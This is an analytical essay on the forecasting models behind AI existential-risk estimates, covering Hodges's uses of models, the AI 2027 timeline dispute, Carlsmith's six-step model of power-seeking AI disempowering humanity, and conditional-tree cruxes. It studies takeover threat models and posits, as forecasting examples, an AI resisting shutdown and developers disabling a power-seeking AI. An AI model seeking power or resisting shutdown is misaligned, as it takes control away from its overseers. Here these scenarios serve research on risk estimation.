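| A fortiori argument | Rejecting a weapon that fails even in an easy simulation | All three parts of the argument hold |
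| Aid to thinking | Suggesting how to move supplies in wartime | It prompts many good ideas for its cost |
| Selling an idea | An architect's scale model | It represents the idea and displays its benefits |
| Training | A railway simulator | Trainees learn the desired behaviour |

Realism sometimes doesn't matter. In railway simulators, the telegraph poles passing the side windows can seem to flicker at certain speeds, which distracts trainees, so some designers replaced them with black and white stripes.

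A management system can also work well with a false model. The Air Force tried out a program called DRIVE to schedule repairs. DRIVE relied on a model in which parts failed more predictably than decades of data showed, but early results suggested that it scheduled repairs as intended. Managers could measure how well it did this without believing the model. However, they couldn't test DRIVE in a simulation that used the same model, because failures would be more predictable there than in reality. A company could similarly judge a program for detecting misuse of its AI by how much misuse it catches, but no government could judge a system for preventing extinction by its results.

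People can easily slip from one use of a model into another. One of Hodges's colleagues defended models of nuclear exchanges as mere bookkeeping. Hodges agreed that this was true of the input data but not of the results, because calculating the results required untested claims about nuclear war. Similarly, a spreadsheet could persuade the Navy that it was trading spending on transport against spending on spare parts, without being a reliable guide to how much the Navy would save by changing the balance. Hodges says analysts who use a model to sell an idea have to believe the benefits are real and explain what the model can't do.

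### Arguments from a deliberately low estimate

An a fortiori argument shows that a conclusion holds in a case unfavourable to it, and therefore holds even more strongly in the real one. A RAND researcher used one to defend JANUS, a combat simulation in which weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. If an exotic weapon performs badly in JANUS, it should do even worse in real combat, so JANUS can justify rejecting a weapon but not buying one.

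Hodges divides the argument into three parts:

1. If the model's assumptions were true, a particular policy would be preferable.
2. The assumptions mark a boundary of the real situation, so reality can differ from them only in one direction.
3. Differences in that direction favour the policy.

The official who was considering a $5 billion policy to remove a tenth of the risk of a $50 trillion loss could try to make such an argument. She assumes a deliberately low probability of extinction from AI, 0.2%, which is about half the superforecasters' median from 2022. The policy then prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, twice its cost. If the true probability is higher, the policy seems to be worth even more, so she can apparently adopt it without knowing the true figure.

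The first part of the argument is arithmetic, which anyone can check. The second part needs evidence from outside the model that the risk is at least 0.2%. An assumption isn't a lower limit just because most people's estimates are higher. The best fifth of the superforecasters in 2022 gave a median of 0.088%, at which the policy would prevent an expected loss of $4.4 billion, less than its estimated cost of $5 billion. The official also has to know that she hasn't overestimated the loss or the fraction of the risk that the policy removes, or underestimated the cost.

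The third part is easy to overlook, but a higher risk favours the policy only if the policy still works when the risk is high. Suppose AI is much harder to control than the official assumed, so that the true probability is 3% and the policy removes only 0.3% of the risk. The policy then prevents an expected loss of $4.5 billion, which is less than it costs. Her argument fails even though the risk is higher than she estimated, because she overestimated how much of it the policy would remove.

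She may not find this mistake by rerunning her model with a higher probability. Hodges accepts such a check if only the model's parameter values are in doubt. If the model may also be wrong about how the policy works, she needs evidence about the policy itself. Even if all three parts hold, the argument shows only that the policy is worth its cost. At a probability of 3%, some other policy might be much better.

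The official can avoid defending a minimum probability by assuming the risk of extinction is zero. Suppose a rule requiring AI companies to report security breaches would cost $1 billion and prevent $1.5 billion of losses from ordinary cybercrime. The rule is worthwhile even if AI will never cause extinction, and a risk of extinction could weaken the case only if the rule increased that risk. The official now needs evidence about cybercrime, which is much easier to get than evidence about extinction. Such a rule also meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

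An opponent of the $200 billion policy, which had a threshold of 4%, could likewise reject it by showing that the true probability is below 4%. That upper limit would be as hard to defend as the official's lower limit, since a quarter of the AI experts in 2022 gave 12% or more. The fact that the estimates are untested doesn't establish that the probability is below 4%.

Hodges thinks simple models are usually best for these arguments, because each extra unknown parameter needs a limit in the right direction and a complicated program is more likely to contain unnoticed mistakes.

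### What a model can suggest

Hodges argues that a bad model can reveal only its own assumptions, though analysts often claim that it gives them insight. Most surprising results come from errors in the data or the program, or from an arbitrary assumption that stood in for a vague belief. If a surprising result holds up when checked, the analyst has learned what the assumptions imply and can then find out whether the same is true of the world. So a bad model can suggest something true, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

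This limit also applies to experience gained from a model. A retired Air Force pilot said that JANUS gave him his first chance to attack a column of tanks. Hodges asks whether the pilot learned about attacking real tanks or only about attacking tanks in JANUS.

An unvalidated model can still be useful for learning what a set of assumptions implies. RAND researchers studied simple battle models in which one side withdraws when the ratio of forces becomes bad enough. Each assumption may seem reasonable, but together they made the outcome extremely sensitive to tiny changes in some inputs. Modellers then had to either show that real combat is equally chaotic or change their beliefs. They might not have noticed the problem without writing the assumptions down.

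Hodges was less tolerant of analysts using a model to get a number accepted. One RAND manager argued that some decisions require a specific number, such as the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty, and that people might reject it unless a model produced it. He saw no harm in this if the analysts were satisfied that the number was good. Hodges objected that the practice concealed the real basis for the number. A forecaster who already believes that the risk of extinction is 5% could do the same by adjusting a model until it gives 5%.

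A model intended to stimulate ideas should produce as many good ones as possible for its cost. Hodges proposes a slightly facetious test. Researchers prepare briefing charts with blanks for a combat model's results, and pay Hodges's 15-year-old nephew to fill them in. They then look for a plausible explanation for each set of numbers, and discard the sets they can't explain. Hodges says this would leave them in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced the numbers. The nephew would probably produce more useless charts than the model, but he would be much cheaper.

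An obvious objection to Hodges's test is that a model's results, unlike the nephew's, follow from assumptions about combat. Hodges answers that modellers usually check whether results look reasonable and change the model if they don't. After enough changes, the results may depend more on what the modellers found plausible than on their original assumptions. But his test is unfair to a model whose makers don't change it when its results surprise them. The battle models showed that a set of reasonable assumptions has an absurd consequence, which the nephew's numbers could never do.

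### Explanation, questions and the appearance of knowledge

Hodges's argument applies well beyond combat. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Their examples include the models of water moving through rock that governments use to judge whether a site is safe for nuclear waste. Modellers never have complete measurements of the rock, and the conditions may change. Even a model that matches every measurement may be wrong, because two errors can cancel out and a different model might match just as well. They cite a review of five models whose predictions researchers later checked, and none had accurately predicted the future.

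These failures show that fitting past data is weak evidence that a model can predict. But Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can support a model to some degree. A groundwater model can at least match measurements from wells, while a model of human extinction has no measurements of the outcome to match.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding further study. By changing one assumption at a time, researchers can find which unknowns affect the result most and collect data on those. They also recommend using models to challenge accepted ideas, because a model can easily confirm its maker's biases. When public safety is at stake, they say, the modeller must show how closely the model corresponds to reality and where the correspondence ends.

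In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) lists sixteen reasons besides prediction for building a model. One is explanation. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although nobody can use it to predict when and where the next one will happen. Another is deciding what to look for. Physicists searched for radio waves only after Maxwell's equations implied that they exist. Epstein also thinks models can "discipline the dialogue" about policy by revealing trade-offs and uncertainties, though people still have to use their judgement.

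Epstein tells critics that everyone uses models, because anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold relies on assumptions, even if they are unstated and possibly inconsistent. When critics ask whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs. His argument is a good reason to write assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make the written model more accurate than the unwritten one. People may also trust the written model more than they should, because equations look more scientific than a hunch.

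The economist Robert Pindyck argues that integrated assessment models, which estimate the damage in dollars from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, create this kind of false confidence. In *Climate Change Policy*, he objects that some inputs, such as the discount rate, are arbitrary but have huge effects on the result. He also says that the models' account of the damage from climate change has no basis in theory or data, and that they provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considers the most important factor. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2017) concludes that the models are "close to useless" for policy analysis and can mislead policymakers into thinking that the forecasts are scientific.

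Pindyck also reports that some economists and climate scientists defend the models by saying that policy analysis needs some kind of model, and that analysts can allow for their ignorance by using Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each possible value of an unknown parameter a probability, then runs the model many times with randomly drawn values to produce a range of results.

Pindyck, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), says economists don't know the right probabilities for the parameters, or even the right equations. He thinks it would be more informative to vary a few key parameters and see how the result changes. Hodges wrote in 1991 that many modellers seem to think only their parameters are uncertain, although a few questions usually show that their equations are too. A Monte Carlo simulation that varies only the parameters can therefore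 give a range that seems to account for uncertainty but leaves out the largest source of error.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes Pindyck as preferring a simpler approach that concentrates on the likelihood and impact of a catastrophic climate outcome. Someone would still have to make an untested estimate of that likelihood, but readers could see that it was a judgement, whereas in a complicated model they might mistake it for a calculation.

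A modest remedy is to label models more carefully. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, suggest descriptions such as "valid for exploratory analysis". Such labels would help readers of the original study, but a journalist or politician can easily repeat a model's estimate without the label.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may go on to kill everyone. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. The scenario came with a model of when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any programming task the company's best engineer could do, but much faster and more cheaply. The group presented 2027 as a plausible year for superhuman AI, not as its median forecast.

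The simpler version of the model extends measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The modellers put the horizon for an 80% success rate at 15 minutes in 2025 and projected when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, thought this would require a horizon of 10 years, and a colleague thought 1.5 months would be enough.

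titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objects most strongly to a curve to which the modellers gave a probability of about 40%. On this curve, the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Adding up the times for n doublings gives

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + … + 4.5 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n is, the total never reaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. Getting from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours, takes ten doublings and 29 months. If AI systems had started at 15 nanoseconds, they would have needed about 46 doublings, but these would have taken only 45 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the lower starting point would instead have delayed the date by more than 13 years. (These calculations leave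 out the model's further assumption that AI speeds up AI research.)

The early date depends heavily on the 10% figure, for which titotal found little justification. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), AI Futures Project agrees that its original reasoning was underdeveloped. But it argues that doublings should get faster, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, and because very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. These reasons support some acceleration, but they don't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. If each took 5% less, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

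titotal also found that some of the published evidence had little to do with the results. The group's preferred, more complicated version seemed to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. In fact, the forecasters had chosen the relevant dates themselves, and Lifland said only that the fitted curve had informed their choices. A graph that members of the group shared online to illustrate the forecast didn't come from the model at all. Lifland later compared it with the model's own results and agreed that it wasn't representative. The graph fell short even of Hodges's standard for selling an idea, because it misrepresented the model it was meant to illustrate.

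titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend using METR's 11 data points, though sometimes only by ignoring the earlier ones. titotal doesn't endorse any of them.

| Assumption about progress | A 1.5-month horizon arrives | A 10-year horizon arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The colleague's median settings for the AI 2027 curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
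| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The long-term growth rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth slows and stops at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project liked this demonstration and accepted several of titotal's corrections. One error had made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months too early. Fixing this and other problems, some found by another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group considers such changes normal in a new field and still thinks its model was among the best available.

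The two sides also disagree about how well a model has to match the past. With the error corrected, the disputed curve fitted METR's earlier data much better. The group admits this was lucky, because it hadn't checked the fit before publishing. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* suggests that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. But even a close match would only weakly support the forecast, since curves that give very different forecasts fit the same data.

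titotal accepts "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise but objects when people base life decisions on them. The AI Futures Project replies that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. It compares *AI 2027* to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare although nobody can predict the war. It also says that those forces should base decisions on their war games.

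Preparing people and informing decisions are different uses of a model, and they can conflict. At the US Army's National Training Center, visiting brigades fight a resident team that has unrealistic advantages, such as knowing the terrain extremely well, so that every mistake the visitors make has consequences. Hodges points out that this makes the exercises less useful for analysis, since a brigade may lose only because of those advantages. Likewise, a detailed scenario about 2027 could prepare readers for rapid change without being evidence that rapid change is likely.

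The flawed model was better than none for anyone who wants to examine a forecast. The modellers had published their program, so titotal could find a nine-month error, whereas nobody could have found such an error in Lifland's intuition. Finding the error doesn't show that the corrected date is accurate, or that people make better decisions with the model than without it.

Someone who rejects the complicated model can extend METR's long-term trend instead of relying on intuition. That is also an explicit model, with far fewer assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, argues that people who refuse to act on a bad model are relying on an unstated one, such as the belief that they should usually stay in their current job. Epstein makes the same point about unwritten assumptions. This argument is a reason to state a model openly, but not to prefer the complicated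 model to a simple trend.

Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. He says that someone who ignores AI forecasts is in effect assuming that powerful AI is far away. Suppose a student would skip law school only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were above 40%. She would have skipped it based on the original model's estimate of 55%, but gone based on the corrected estimate of 30%. If her threshold had been 20%, she would have skipped it under either estimate.

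Both sides recommend plans that work under many different assumptions, though the AI Futures Project insists on including the early dates. The reply to titotal expresses doubt that good plans of this kind exist in AI governance, because what is politically possible within five years differs from what is possible over decades. An a fortiori argument can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a government in 2025 considered a five-year programme to train AI inspectors, which would be worthwhile if superhuman coders arrived in 2035. If they arrived in 2027 instead, the need for inspectors would be more urgent, but the inspectors would not yet be ready. The government could safely assume the late date only for measures it could complete much sooner.

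## How decomposed models locate disagreement

When two people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and 0.04%, their totals don't show what they disagree about. A decomposed model can help them find out by splitting the catastrophe into steps, so that each person can give a probability for every step.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith built a widely discussed model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help them. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

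The table shows how such systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most of the work |
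| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control after the first disasters |
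| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

Carlsmith counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be, so people might survive such a catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow these steps exactly, such as one caused by systems scientists build out of curiosity.

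He asked readers not to rely much on the total. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The updated report still contains the original probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about.

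### Splitting the gap between two totals

If one person gives the steps probabilities a₁ to a₆ and another gives them b₁ to b₆, the ratio of their totals A and B is the product of the ratios for the steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(A/B) = ln(a₁/b₁) + ln(a₂/b₂) + … + ln(a₆/b₆).

Each term divided by the sum is that step's share of the disagreement. The next table compares Carlsmith with an invented sceptic.

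| Step | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 5% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 6% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 10% | 4 | 29% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 16% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 8 | 43% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 1% |
| Total | 5.1% | 0.04% | 127 | 100% |

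Steps 3 and 5 account for about 70% of the gap. If the sceptic accepted Carlsmith's figures for just those two steps, the sceptic's total would rise to 1.3%, about a quarter of Carlsmith's. Arguing about when APS systems will arrive would do little to narrow the gap.

The shares would be less useful in percentage points, because they would depend on who changes their mind. Adopting Carlsmith's 40% for step 5 would raise the sceptic's total by 0.3 points, while adopting the sceptic's 5% would lower Carlsmith's total by 4.5 points. The logarithmic share is 43% in both cases. However, the logarithmic shares are not a guide to expected harm, because an official who multiplies the total by a loss needs to know how many percentage points a step adds or removes.

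This arithmetic works even if neither person's estimates are accurate, but the two people have to mean the same thing by each step.

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed with one another even more than he and the invented sceptic do. Open Philanthropy asked people to comment on his draft, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the responses of twelve who agreed to publish them. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and the middle two are 2% and 3.5%.

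Two reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, gave totals of 0.5% and 0.4%, which alone would not show that they disagreed. Both totals reflect doubts that APS systems will arrive by 2070. But Aschenbrenner gave step 3 the same 40% as Carlsmith. He gave step 6 only 50%, because he thought the systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Garfinkel gave step 3 only 15%, because selecting systems that don't seek power might be easy in practice. New evidence that safety training fails could therefore change Garfinkel's total much more than Aschenbrenner's.

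In 2023, Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters similar questions. Their medians for the first three steps were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's. For the last three they were 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower than his. So these superforecasters mostly accepted that people would build powerful AI and have trouble making it safe, but they expected people to prevent or contain the damage. A reader could not tell this from their median total alone, which was 1%.

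Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives only 0.2%. This doesn't mean any of them made a mistake, because a different person can have the median answer at each step, so the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the products. For the same reason, dividing a gap among the steps is less exact for two groups than for two people.

### Disputes about the steps themselves

Some people reject the steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, writes that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low. He thinks survival requires many things to go right, whereas Carlsmith's model implies that catastrophe requires many things to go wrong.

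Whether a model lists the steps required for catastrophe or those required for survival can greatly change its result. Someone who tends to give any uncertain step a 70% probability would put catastrophe at 24% if it required four such steps. If survival required four, the same person would put survival at 24% and therefore catastrophe at 76%.

Wording may also affect the estimates. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's work, pointed out that 5% means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed high to the reader. Carlsmith had tried to guard against such effects by restating each step as its opposite, and he got the same total. But humanity still survives in the restated version if any one step fails, so the restatement doesn't address Soares's objection.

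When people reject some of the steps, they can sometimes merge those steps into larger ones that everyone accepts. Carlsmith wrote a three-step version, and Soares gave figures for nearly the same three steps.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 10% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Unsafe ones in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 55% |
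| Total | about 5% | about 77% | 100% |

Over half of the gap between their estimates concerns what happens once people are using unsafe systems. Soares doubts that society would respond competently, even after warnings. The merged steps are less detailed than the original six, but both men have given numbers for them.

A more serious problem is that the two people may be imagining different situations. At step 4, they estimate what would happen if the first three steps had come true. Carlsmith might picture companies competing recklessly, while a sceptic pictures cautious companies that have run into a hard technical problem. They could then give different probabilities without disagreeing about either situation. Carlsmith acknowledges that people who dispute a step may not have the same thing in mind, but adds that each person can at least use the model consistently to work out their own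 view.

An invented case shows how this can mislead. Suppose the world is either careless or careful. In a careless world, steps 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Two people agree on all of this, but one thinks the world has a 50% chance of being careless and the other thinks 10%. Their probabilities for the three steps together are 25.7% and 5.2%. Splitting this gap between the steps assigns 61% of it to step 3, 33% to step 4 and 6% to step 5. The two people disagree only about how careful the world is likely to be, but the split makes them seem to disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe.

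The same example shows why later probabilities have to take earlier steps into account. For the first person, each of the three steps has a 45% chance before we know whether the others happen. Multiplying the three chances gives 9.1%, much less than the correct 25.7%, because if step 3 happens, the world is probably careless, which makes steps 4 and 5 more likely. Carlsmith lists failing to update on earlier steps as one of the biases of arguments with many steps.

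He also warns that a long chain can push the total down. If people won't go above 90% for any step, six steps can't produce a total above 53%, and twelve can't produce one above 28%. One of his reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, worried about this. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many steps. His own estimate from three steps was also about 5%, though he admits this is weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in six steps. A fairer test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others.

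A bias that lowers everyone's probabilities by the same proportion would leave the ratios between them unchanged, so a model could give totals that are much too low and still locate a disagreement correctly. But a reluctance to go above 90% mostly affects worried people, who would otherwise give the highest figures. It would make the gap between them and less worried people look smaller than it is, and hide the steps where worried people are nearly certain.

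Splitting an event into alternative causes can have the opposite effect. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. When a diagram left out some causes, people should have assigned a much higher probability to "all other problems", but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Dividing one cause into two also made it seem more important.

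Similarly, a model that lists five routes to an AI catastrophe may make the catastrophe seem more likely than a model that lists two, and a list of ways to regain control may make step 5 seem less likely. People who use a decomposed model to locate a disagreement should therefore check whether it stays in the same place when they divide the catastrophe differently.

### What a total means when the steps are uncertain

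Carlsmith multiplied point estimates, but someone may be unsure whether a step has a 10% or a 90% chance. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest held by a funder, the Future Fund, examines how much this uncertainty matters. In its survey, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probabilities of steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Unlike Carlsmith, they assumed someone would invent artificial general intelligence, and they considered only catastrophes in which the AI is out of control. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

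The essay then describes 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Most results were low because one low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't compensate, since a probability can't exceed 100%. The essay gives the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%, as its best estimate of the risk.

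The simulations don't justify replacing 18.7% with 1.6% in a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 36% or 0.1%. The overall chance of catastrophe is the average, about 18%. The geometric mean is 1.9%, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds would expect to lose heavily. When a computer picks the answers for each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from chance variation. So the simulations leave the total almost unchanged and show that it combines many low estimates with a few very high ones.

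This pattern could still affect a decision, because an official might act differently if she learned whether the risk was 36% or 0.1%. The essay recommends spending much more on finding out.

The essay also says that its method works badly if the answers are related. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to contain, but the simulations could combine one respondent's pessimism about the first with another's optimism about the second. Many of the simulated forecasters may therefore have a mix of views that no respondent holds. When asked directly for the total, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. This may be higher than 18.7% because people who gave high answers to one step tended to give high answers to others, though respondents may also have been thinking of routes that the steps left out.

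The survey also compared the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, some only marginally, with the whole sample. The product of the experts' average answers was 29.6%. According to the essay, almost all of the difference seems to come from one step, whether the AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. The experts gave this step 75.9%, and the whole sample gave it 57.0%. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 62% of the gap, so the essay correctly identifies the largest source of disagreement but overstates its importance. Another 23% comes from whether people would deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. Experts thought this less likely, which left more probability for a catastrophe caused by an AI out of control.

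A single chain of steps leaves out many connections. One AI company's success in making its system safe doesn't guarantee the next company's, and faster progress might affect every later step. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to draw a fuller map, in which one assumption can influence several others. Such a map could represent the careless and careful worlds directly, so that a disagreement about carelessness would appear once instead of three times. But users would have to estimate many more conditional probabilities, most of them as untested as Carlsmith's.

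### Finding questions that would change people's minds

When two people disagree about step 5, they need a crux to know what evidence to look for. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) rate a crux by its value of information, meaning how much they expect its answer to change a belief rather than how much it would improve a decision.

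Let U be the catastrophe and c the event that the question asks about. The measure is

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)],

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the extra logarithmic penalty that a forecaster should expect for saying q when the probability is p. The value of information is therefore how much the forecaster expects to improve her score on U by learning whether c happens. It is highest for a question that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. McCaslin and colleagues report results as a percentage of this maximum, because a forecaster who starts at one in a million has little uncertainty to remove.

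The Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples in its summary of the 2023 study of worried people and sceptics, which it calls an adversarial collaboration. The last row of this table is calculated from the formula.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
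| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information, as a share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The event is a reassuring one for the worried participant, perhaps a breakthrough in making AI safe, and an alarming one for the sceptic. The sceptic's estimate moves by fewer percentage points, but the answer removes a larger share of their uncertainty.

An alarming event can also be useless as a crux. The data that the Forecasting Research Institute released with the study include the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance of a serious wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks before 2030, but her estimate for catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

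The answer to a question can change someone's probability estimate a lot without changing their decision. The official's $50 billion policy was worth supporting above a threshold of 1%. Depending on the answer, the worried participant's estimate would be 6.2% or 29.7%, and they would support the policy either way. The sceptic's estimate would be 3.37% or 0.41%, so the answer would determine whether the sceptic supported the policy. By the official's figures, the answer would be worth about $24 billion to the sceptic, even though it would change the sceptic's estimate by only a few percentage points.

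To measure whether an answer would bring two people closer together, the institute uses the value of discrimination. McCaslin and colleagues calculate how much each person would gain by adopting the other's probability if the other were right, and combine the two gains into a measure of disagreement. The value of discrimination is

VOD = current disagreement − [P(c) × disagreement if c happens + P(not c) × disagreement if c doesn't happen].

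The two people may disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. If the formula gives a negative value, they should expect to disagree more once they know whether c is true.

For example, a worried person and a sceptic might consider whether an AI will resist being shut down by 2030.

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI resists | 80% | 20% | |
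| Catastrophe if it does | 24% | 4.2% | 19.8 points |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 4% | 0.2% | 3.8 points |
| Catastrophe overall | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

The worried person gives odds of 4 to 1 and the sceptic gives 1 to 4, so the compromise is 50%. The expected gap after 2030 is therefore 11.8 percentage points, which means the question should close 38% of the current gap. On the institute's logarithmic measure, it should close 58%.

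If the two people had given the event the same probability, the question could not have reduced their expected disagreement on either measure. Each person's total is an average over the two answers, weighted by how likely that person thinks each answer is. When the weights are the same, the gap between the totals can't be larger than the average of the gaps under each answer. So even a question that both people consider important isn't expected to bring them closer if they agree on how likely each answer is.

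### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews with experts could produce better cruxes than the questions people already forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they worked with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as the 2022 tournament had defined it. Then they named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot, usually at three successive dates. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

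A team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite answers, which was sometimes difficult. For example, when one participant suggested the arrival of APS systems, the team wrote a question on whether Carlsmith will say, by 2030, that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists.

Eight skilled forecasters then judged the questions. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could have been due to chance.

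| Question | Source | Average share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large numbers of deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Does OpenAI announce that it has solved superintelligence alignment? | Platform | 0.28% |
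| Does a computer pass the Turing test in a famous bet? | Platform | 0.27% |

The best new question was over 20 times as informative as the best platform question, but it would still leave most of the forecasters' uncertainty in place. The comparison also favoured the interviews, because participants had tried to suggest informative questions, whereas people on the platforms choose questions for many reasons. It shows that asking for informative questions works better than relying on popularity. The researchers didn't compare the tree of successive events with simply asking experts for good cruxes, so we can't tell whether the tree was necessary.

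The forecasters spent at most a minute on each question. The scores measure only how much they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will once the answers are known.

Superforecasters generally seemed to prefer questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in making AI safe. The samples were too small to be sure of this difference.

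People can also disagree about which way an answer should move their estimates. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems deprived many people of rights by 2030 as if they didn't. When Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024) announced the results in a forum post, also called *Conditional Trees*, a reader, Will Aldred, questioned this figure. He agreed that such an event would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but pointed out that it might also persuade governments to act.

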